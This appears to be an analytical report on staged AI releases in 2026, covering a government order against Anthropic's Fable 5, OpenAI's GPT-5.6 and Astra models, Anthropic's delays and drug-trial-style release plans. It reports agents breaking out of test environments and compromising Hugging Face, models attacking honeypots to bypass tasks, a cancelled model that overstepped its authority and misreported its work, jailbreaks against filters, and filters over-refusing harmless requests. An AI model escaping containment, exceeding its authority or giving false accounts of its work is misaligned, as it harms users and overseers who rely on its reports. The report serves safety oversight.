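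Anthropic's later tests strengthened the argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order protected few people from this technique, because an attacker could have used another model.

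But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they address only part of the worry. A filter that misses a harmless request may also miss a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that it made Fable's filters so broad that a trick can get a probably harmless request past them without coming close to the hacking abilities the filters are meant to block. A universal jailbreak would have undermined this reply, but nobody had found one by 30 June.

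White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, 2026). Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). His resistance doesn't show whether he was protecting sales or defending a sound technical judgement, because Anthropic had never said what finding would make it withdraw a model.

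The government also had mixed motives. The Washington Examiner reports suspicions that a group linked to China had reached Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, describe officials' anger that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials may therefore have wanted to restrict Anthropic before they found evidence to justify it, just as critics accuse developers of deciding to launch first and finding the evidence later.

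Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of laws on transferring sensitive technology, which the order extended to merely using a model.

### What changed before it came back

Anthropic and the government had reached an impasse by 16 June. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The government accepted less and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

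Lutnick's letter, a copy of which Reuters saw, also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks itself, cooperate on rules for its present and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its strongest models and a substantial amount of computing power.

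The restored model was slightly worse for customers. Its new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding, a drawback Anthropic acknowledged. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only for slightly more than 100 US companies and agencies. When Fable 5 returned to general release, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The order therefore restricted trusted access for longer than it interrupted the public release, even though the flaw Amazon found was in the public model's filters.

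Amazon found a new way past Fable's safeguards within days of the release, despite long testing before launch in which the US government took part. That supports the argument that use reveals things that testing misses, even if this discovery was minor. The discovery led to a withdrawal and an added safeguard. But Anthropic's plan had not provided for a withdrawal in these circumstances, and the company argued against it until the order arrived. So the case does not meet the condition on cause if the question is whether a developer's own release strategy works.

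Anthropic's proposal for avoiding another such dispute is a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

A scale agreed in advance would have shortened the June argument. But Anthropic had rested its case against the order on the first point, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-2 sizes. As other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak adds less to what is already available, so its score falls even though the model is no safer.

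Anthropic also did not name a score at which it would take a model offline. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start adding protections immediately. It could keep that promise without withdrawing the model.

### GPT-5.6 and a preview on request

By late June the government was also shaping releases before they reached the public. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. It was prepared for a possible staggered launch but not for the limits it got, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June the model went to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. In its own announcement, OpenAI said more mildly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

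In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for starting small. It said that the government had asked for a limited preview, though it objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". It also said that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Both reasons can be true, but the objection makes it likely that OpenAI would have run a larger preview if the government had not asked for a limited one.

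Besides satisfying officials, OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its new safeguards, which can pause a response while a second model reviews the conversation, got in the way of ordinary work. Twenty trusted companies can answer that question fairly well. To find weaknesses in the safeguards, OpenAI relied on expert testers and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

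Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions as they arose, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This was well within the "coming weeks" OpenAI had announced at the start, so the preview itself doesn't seem to have changed the date.

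Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, whose technical abilities he called impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The extra two weeks made the model safer if the changes repaired weaknesses that government testers had found, but did less if they were mostly promises to report and cooperate, like some of those in Lutnick's letter. Either way, the government's request narrowed the first stage, and the results that mattered came as much from the government's tests and meetings as from the 20 companies.

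The intervention makes later decisions to hold back a model harder to interpret. Before June 2026, a US developer that held back a finished model was most likely responding to its own evidence, its costs or its competitors. Since then, it may also be trying to avoid an order like the one against Fable 5, in which case it would have good reason to describe the delay as its own caution.

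## Releases cancelled or held back before launch

The order against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 came from the US government. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models on their own initiative, and OpenAI cancelled a planned public release. These decisions count against critics' claim that launches always go ahead. But the companies mostly stopped models that no customer had used, so it is less clear that an early stage of release produced the evidence for stopping them.

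A break-in at Hugging Face in July prompted some of this caution. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during the test. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped their test environments that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

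### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused some training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter rules. OpenAI waited longer to resume its larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It restarted a large one on 28 August and was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these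 pauses and also announces that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

To reach the Critical level, a model must be able to do something like find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attack code for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by outside or in-house experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

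OpenAI could have learned all of this without giving a single customer access. In that respect the rating resembles the invented Norwell's biology test.

OpenAI said that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it improved the safeguards. It published two comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured both itself:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
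| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task | 56% | 0% |

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would get at least one forbidden answer 59 per cent of the time from Astra, compared with more than 99 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and these figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also filters conversations and checks accounts for abuse, so attackers should succeed less often against the whole system.

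The other comparison tests whether a model acting on its own stays within what OpenAI calls its authorised scope. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack to get round the task. It switched off the safeguards that customers would have, so the 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reflect normal use. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

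OpenAI did not say how many honeypot tests it ran. If it ran 100, a model that cheats one time in 100 would still have had a 37 per cent chance of passing them all, and about ten in a group of 1,000 such agents would cheat. The honeypots also imitated one known incident, so they are good evidence that OpenAI had fixed something close to that fault, but much weaker evidence about how Astra would behave when a different shortcut was available.

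OpenAI began launching Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating. It first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, then planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. It also warned that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI announced that it suspected Astra would warrant its most serious rating 25 days before it confirmed the rating and judged the model safe enough to release in the same post. It had been working on safeguards in the meantime, so the simultaneous decision is less damning than it looks. A company that waits for a final rating before starting on safeguards would be slower without being any safer. The weakness is in the standard for release, because outsiders can't check whether a model meets it by looking up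 a number. In 2024 OpenAI told the NTIA that safeguards would have to bring the risk down to "Medium", whereas in 2026 it concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI held back something it wanted to launch, and it had stated its concern in advance. The evidence came from laboratory tests of Astra and from an accident involving other agents. OpenAI gave no original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay lasted days or months.

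### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) carried the same news.

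The model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in reporting back to the user. In a hypothetical case, an agent asked to find a cheaper phone contract would exceed its authority if it found one and cancelled the old contract without asking. It would also misreport its work if it told the user that it had compared ten offers when only six of the pages had loaded. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of what the agent did is unlikely to notice that it exceeded its authority.

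Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave roughly this explanation of scope in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Science Media Centre's collection of researchers' comments. But he was interpreting OpenAI's words, since the company had "not publicly stated what those means". In its September post on Astra, OpenAI had promised a very high standard of alignment for models with such strong hacking ability. It published Astra's results but no minimum that a successor would have to reach. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kind of fault stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how serious it was. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, who supported the decision, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

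Even so, this is the clearest case of a developer cancelling a planned public release on safety grounds. The developer had a release date and gave a reason for cancelling that related to the model's behaviour. No law or known order required it to cancel.

The case also weakens OpenAI's argument that lessons carry over smoothly from one model to the next. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it stayed within its scope. Four weeks later it cancelled an update to Astra because of a failure in the same area. Small updates can therefore undo a safety improvement, as they did with GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI had no tests for flattery in 2025, but by September 2026 it had tests for scope and acted on them.

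Barez welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned against training the model until it passes the tests that exposed the fault, because that may not remove the cause. If OpenAI releases a repaired version, a better score on the old tests will be weak evidence that the fault is fixed unless the model also does well on tests it was not trained to pass.

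Baronchelli thought it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The analogy is fair about the duty to wait, but car brakes have agreed standards and independent inspectors. His research also shows that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, and that group size can change the result. A model might therefore pass every laboratory test and still misbehave when customers run thousands of copies. This is an argument for watching its early use closely, though a preview with a few dozen users might miss the problem too.

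Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step on a much larger journey" and wanted governments rather than companies to set enforceable limits. None of the three thought OpenAI should have released the model.

### Anthropic's three delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced several delays at once, and much of the coverage merged them. CyberScoop's headline, for example, attached a six-week delay to Anthropic's "latest frontier model", and its article treated that as a delay to the model's release. The six weeks apply only to training. The passages that CyberScoop quotes describe separate decisions about release and about use by Anthropic's staff:

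- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches.
- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.
- It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

Anthropic tied the end of the release hold to improvements in its misuse classifiers rather than to a date. These classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and Amodei wrote that the company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

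However, it would not work as a stopping rule, because Amodei gave no score for the classifiers to reach, no test to measure them, and no outside body to judge the result. He also did not name the launches that had moved. With Claude for Chrome, Anthropic had at least published the starting rate of successful attacks and said it wanted that rate to fall much closer to zero. Here outsiders have neither a starting rate nor a target, and they will learn that Anthropic considers the classifiers good enough when it resumes its releases.

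The hold's limits are also unclear. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The hold may have started after that launch, or it may apply only to models stronger than Fable 5.2, as Amodei's reference to "more capable models" suggests. In either case, customers kept access to everything they already had.

The delay to internal deployment got less attention but is closer to staged release as its defenders describe it. Anthropic restricted use of the model by its staff, who were the first users, while it strengthened monitoring and controls. This resembles OpenAI's pause of its long-running model earlier in the year. Amodei did not say whether the restriction followed something that staff had seen the model do. If it did, this case would come closest of any in this report to meeting the four conditions.

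The pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay's main purposes are to secure the company's model weights and to improve alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

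During the delay, Anthropic planned to fix weaknesses in its systems, set up highly restricted computers for sensitive models, clean the data and environments it trains models on, and replace outside software with its own. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. But Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

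All of that may make the next model safer, but it isn't a halt in a staged release, because Anthropic had planned no release stage for a model it had not begun to train.

### How much the delays cost

Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent the day the essay came out and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI.

The share price is a poor guide here because several other things were pushing it up. MSCI, a company whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its main global index after trading closed that day, which forced those funds to buy the shares. The shares had already risen about 11 per cent on the Friday before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, also credited new "buy"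 ratings from several banks and bargain-hunters who bought when the price fell below its $83 listing price. The article suggested that the essay had helped too, by easing some investors' worries.

Investors had also known about the training delay for five weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business. A rise on 30 November can't have been a reaction to news already in the prospectus, though the essay may have made more people aware of it.

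The blogger takes this as evidence of marketing, because Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership. But the prospectus can also support the opposite conclusion. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the disclosure is better evidence that the delay was real than an essay would be. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

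Outside evaluators might be able to check when a training run began. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the access is that broad, arguing that the companies are holding some back to protect trade secrets. Even limited access might be enough to confirm the date, if Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish it.

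Forecasters have also tried to estimate what the training delay does for safety. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the future pace of AI, calculated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. These are the results in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

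| Anthropic's measure | Estimated delay to dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later, research continues | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, if Anthropic kept it up | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |

The estimates depend on Lifland's model of AI progress, which he says is highly uncertain. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because he was measuring how long a rival would have to catch up with Anthropic's next product, while Lifland was measuring how much sooner or later the world would face a dangerous system. A company can lose six weeks of sales on one model without changing the pace of its research much.

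Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was harsher about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thought the wait was "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one, but he would rather the companies stopped research altogether while governments negotiated. Both are judging whether Anthropic has done enough to slow AI down. A release hold could be sincere and follow directly from evidence without slowing AI down enough.

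Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing new models during this period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. By the standard for substitutes, the companies therefore gave up less. Customers could still buy a model newer than GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale.

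Cancelling a model can still be meaningful when the company releases another in its place. If GPT-6.1 Sol passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, then releasing Sol and stopping Astra is what a working check should produce. The cancellation also cost OpenAI the sales that Astra, its strongest new model, would have brought in. Evidence that Sol had the same faults would count against the company, and OpenAI could settle that question by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

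Restricting GPT-6 Astra's hacking features also had commercial advantages for OpenAI. Security companies want those features, and OpenAI sells them access for defensive work. Vetting the buyers may therefore have cost OpenAI little, and it could charge more for something that others could not get. The restriction also helped OpenAI avoid an order like the one against Fable 5. These advantages depended on the danger being real, since security companies would not pay for a model that was bad at finding flaws.

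Some evidence suggests that delaying a release can shrink a company's lead. Amodei wrote on X in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. That view fits the decisions in the autumn of 2026 better than the company's account or its critics' does.

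In Fortune (2026) at the start of September, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler welcomed earlier pauses at Anthropic but wanted slowdowns that were predictable and that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". The November announcement partly met his objection, since it gave the month when training would resume and a reason for holding back releases. Anthropic could still reverse the decision whenever it liked.

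### Meta and Google

Two other developers held back models in 2026, with less explanation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and it supported his argument that companies can be trusted to act alone. He therefore had a motive to publicise the delay whether or not Meta had found a serious fault.

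Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept releasing its smaller Flash models, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). Unless Google links the decision to a safety finding, it belongs with ordinary product cancellations and isn't evidence either way on whether staged releases stop launches.

### Staged release or testing before release

Applied to the five decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, the condition that evidence must come from an earlier stage is the hardest to meet:

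| Decision | What changed | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch delayed by an unknown amount, hacking features restricted | Laboratory tests, and an accident during a test of other agents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October public release cancelled | Internal tests of the model itself |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Some launches postponed | Weak misuse classifiers, source of the finding not given |
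| Anthropic's limit on internal use | Staff access reduced | Not given, possibly staff use |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training start moved from November to January | No specific finding |

The evidence that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra came from testing that model. Defenders of staged release could still call it a stage under OpenAI's "iterative deployment", with the public launch of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September as an earlier step. But OpenAI has not said that anything customers did with GPT-6 Astra in September affected the decision, and it could have run the same internal tests without releasing GPT-6 Astra.

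A better argument is that OpenAI built its honeypots after the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident with earlier agents produced a test that could later stop a newer model. That would be learning across generations of models, but not learning from release, because the agents broke out during an evaluation in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that an ordinary preview would not have revealed the problem.

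These halts are therefore mainly evidence for testing before release. Laboratory tests can find a fault serious enough to cancel a launch, and at least one company will then cancel it. The halts also weaken the part of OpenAI's case that relies on the limits of laboratory testing, because in the company's two clearest halts, it found the problem in laboratory tests without relying on customers.

Anthropic's hold on general releases is the case most likely to change this conclusion. The company has run misuse classifiers on Fable models since June, with many customers and some determined attackers, and found that the classifiers were not good enough for stronger models. It may have learned this from attacks by real users, in which case the wide release of one model exposed a problem that postponed the next. It may equally have learned it from paid testers before any of the postponed launches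 was near. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the attack that persuaded it, or at least when and in what setting the attack was discovered.

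## What a release plan must say in advance to be testable

None of the developers in the cases so far said beforehand exactly which result would stop the next stage. Even OpenAI with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude for Chrome, which said what kind of evidence mattered, gave no figure.

A release plan is testable if an outsider can read it before a stage begins, see the results afterwards and tell whether the developer should hold back the next stage. Writing such a plan means finding and removing any excuse the developer could use to go ahead whatever the results.

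### The excuses a plan has to remove

A developer that promises only to wait if the preview goes badly can decide afterwards what "badly" means, as OpenAI could when its partners' studies of GPT-2 pointed in different directions. Naming the measure in advance prevents this, provided the definition is precise enough that two people using it would count the same incidents. If the measure is a comparison with another model, the developer also has to name that model, because otherwise every release can look safe compared with the last one.

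Without a threshold set in advance, the developer can call any result good enough. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the rates Anthropic published for Claude for Chrome justified wider access.

A developer can set a measure and a threshold and still pass by collecting too little evidence. A weekend trial with twenty friendly customers will almost never produce a serious incident, even if the model is unsafe. The plan must therefore set a minimum number of users and a minimum observation period, and the users have to resemble the people who will get the model next.

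Data can also be missing, for example because the monitoring software breaks for ten days or outside testers get access too late to finish. The developer can then truthfully say it has no evidence of harm and launch, unless the default is to hold the release. Holding by default would also give outside testers more influence, since their unfinished work would delay the launch.

Some incidents will be borderline, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch can interpret each one in the launch's favor without being dishonest. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether the result meets the threshold.

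A release plan must commit the developer to publishing the results by a stated date, whether or not it launches. A developer that publishes only good results can drop the plan whenever the results are bad, and one that doesn't disclose that it halted a release gets no credit for halting it.

### How drug companies stop

Drug companies face a similar temptation, because they may have spent years on a product before learning that it doesn't work. They test a new drug in a small group in Phase I, mainly for safety. In Phase II they look for signs that it works, and in Phase III they try to confirm this in a large group. Then they apply for approval.

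Most drugs don't get that far. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. The last column follows 1,000 programmes from the start of Phase I.

| Stage | Share that fail | Programmes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.7% | 473 |
| Phase II | 72.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 45.0% | 73 |
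| Application for approval | 8.2% | 67 |

The success rate has fallen from 10.4 per cent in a 2014 study to 6.7 per cent. In 2024, Phase III success rose while success in Phases I and II fell, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports no industry-wide change the following year. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn of biases in methods that follow drugs from phase to phase, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

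Many of the 93 per cent of drugs that were stopped failed to help patients, and Chancellor lists weak market potential as a leading reason for dropping a drug, so safety rules did not stop them all. Outsiders have the same trouble guessing a drug company's motives as an AI company's. But the figures show that companies often stop even when they have a great deal to gain from continuing.

Money is part of the reason. Each trial usually costs more than the last, and the drug earns nothing until a regulator approves it, so a company saves money by giving up early. Phase I success fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes to companies now looking for early signs of whether a drug works, to avoid paying for larger trials of weak ones. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because each wider stage brings in more revenue.

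Inside a single trial, the company usually doesn't apply the stopping rule itself. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, reviews the results as they come in and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how these committees should work in draft guidance, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024):

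- Members may take a fee for their work, but should have no other continuing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors.
- People with strong views about the treatment usually shouldn't serve.
- Members agree to a written charter before they see any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It covers the meetings, the data and the planned analyses.
- The committee usually needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early because the drug works.

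Often only the committee can see which treatment is doing better, because the company and the doctors might unintentionally change how they run the trial if they knew the early results. An AI developer's staff might likewise become stricter or looser about what counts as misuse if they could watch the total approach the limit.

The FDA gives the example of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, the Women's Health Initiative, in which researchers planned to watch for extra cases of breast cancer. They halted one part of the trial in 2002, after breast cancer cases crossed a limit they had set in advance.

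The committees are only advisory, however, and FDA requires them only in certain emergency research where patients can't give consent. A company can overrule its committee, but it would do so knowing that independent experts had recommended otherwise.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four phases for bringing AI into clinics. In one, "silent deployment", a system typically runs on real cases without affecting anyone's care. Success in that phase would not be enough to start using the system in patient care. Each move to the next phase would need acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, named people responsible, a procedure for reversing the change and a record of unresolved risks.

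### How software companies reverse

Software companies have automated the decision to continue or reverse a release. Engineers often send a new version to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release, while everyone else keeps the old one. Monitoring software compares the two. If the new version stays within limits that the engineers chose beforehand, more users get it. If it doesn't, the software switches users back to the old version without a manager's approval.

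Suppose a website receives 10 million requests an hour, and one in 1,000 normally fails. Its engineers send 1 per cent of requests to a new version and set the system to restore the old one if more than two in 1,000 of those requests fail in the first hour. At the normal rate, about 100 of the 100,000 requests would fail, and chance alone would almost never produce 200 failures. If the new version fails three times in 1,000, the system will almost certainly restore the old one within the hour.

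This covers most of the parts of a testable plan, including a decision-maker with nothing to gain, since the monitoring program has no sales target. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the measure chosen. An automatic rule based on whether users liked the new version would still have approved the GPT-4o update, and would have done so more quickly.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

Software companies adopt automatic reversal for their own benefit, because a failed web request shows up at once and hurts the company that caused it. Misuse of an AI model may take months to come to light and mostly harms other people, so an AI developer that committed to automatic reversal would be limiting its own choices largely for their benefit.

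Misuse is also deliberate. Unlike a tumour, a criminal may know that a preview is under way and hold off until general release. A clean preview is therefore weaker evidence than a clean drug trial of the same size. The developer needs to keep running the same measure after launch and also set a threshold for withdrawal.

Previews seldom have a comparison group, which drug trials use to separate a drug's effects from illnesses that would have happened anyway. A developer could copy the software method and compare misuse on the new model with misuse on the old one, but it would have to assign accounts to the two models at random.

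Staged AI releases also move faster than clinical trials. The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and FDA says a monitoring committee may be of little value in a short trial that enrols patients quickly. For short trials that still need a committee, FDA suggests planned pauses, for example before doctors raise the dose. AI developers could easily do the same by scheduling a gap between stages, when nobody new gets access and independent reviewers examine the data.

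The largest difference is that the law requires a drug company to persuade a regulator before it can sell a drug, even if the company ignores a bad trial result.

### A worked example

Take Norwell again, the invented developer that previewed its model with 200 security firms. This time it wants to know how often ordinary customers would misuse the model, and in March it publishes the following plan:

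1. The measure is the share of accounts that commit serious misuse within 30 days of joining. A published list defines serious misuse.
2. General release will go ahead only if the 95 per cent upper bound on that share is below 1 in 10,000.
3. The preview will include at least 30,000 accounts, drawn at random from the waiting list, and Norwell will observe each for 30 days.
4. If the monitoring fails or data are missing, the release waits.
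5. Three outsiders with no stake in Norwell or its rivals will count the incidents and apply the rule.
6. Norwell will publish the count whatever it is, and general release will open on 1 June at the earliest.

The upper bound is the highest true rate that is still plausible given the results. If the true rate is p and accounts behave independently, the chance of seeing no misuse in n accounts is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so if no incidents are seen, the upper bound is about 3/n.

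If Norwell had admitted only 5,000 accounts, it would have to hold the release even with no incidents, because the bound would be 6 in 10,000, six times the limit. With 30,000 accounts and no incidents, the bound falls just below 1 in 10,000 and the release goes ahead.

A single incident raises the number of accounts needed to about 47,000. If monitoring detects only half of all misuse, the number needed doubles in every case, because Norwell then misses, on average, one incident for each one it finds.

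| Incidents found | Accounts needed if Norwell detects all misuse | Accounts needed if it detects half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 155,000 |

Norwell can estimate how much misuse its monitors miss by having testers secretly misuse some accounts and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 50 out of 100, the true detection rate could be as low as about 40 per cent, so a cautious plan would require 75,000 accounts even with no incidents.

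After one incident, Norwell might admit more accounts until it reached 47,000, but that would give a risky model a second chance to pass. If the model's true incident rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, its chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 8. International draft guidance, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), warns that changing a trial's size after seeing early results can more than double the chance of a false positive if the analysis ignores the change. Norwell can allow for this by planning both checks in advance and using a stricter bound, say 97.5 per cent, at each. It would then need about 37,000 accounts with no incidents or 56,000 with one.

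The rule will sometimes hold back a model that is safe enough. If one account in 100,000 would misuse the model, which is a tenth of the limit, there is a 26 per cent chance that the first 30,000 accounts include at least one that does. Norwell can reduce the risk of holding back such a model by running a bigger preview.

By this standard, most previews to date have been much too small. Claude for Chrome's pilot of 1,000 people could have ruled out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, even if Anthropic had detected every case. A preview of 75,000 accounts would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's user base, so a large developer could run one without much difficulty. A start-up with a few thousand customers couldn't run one that size, though a model with so few users also does less damage.

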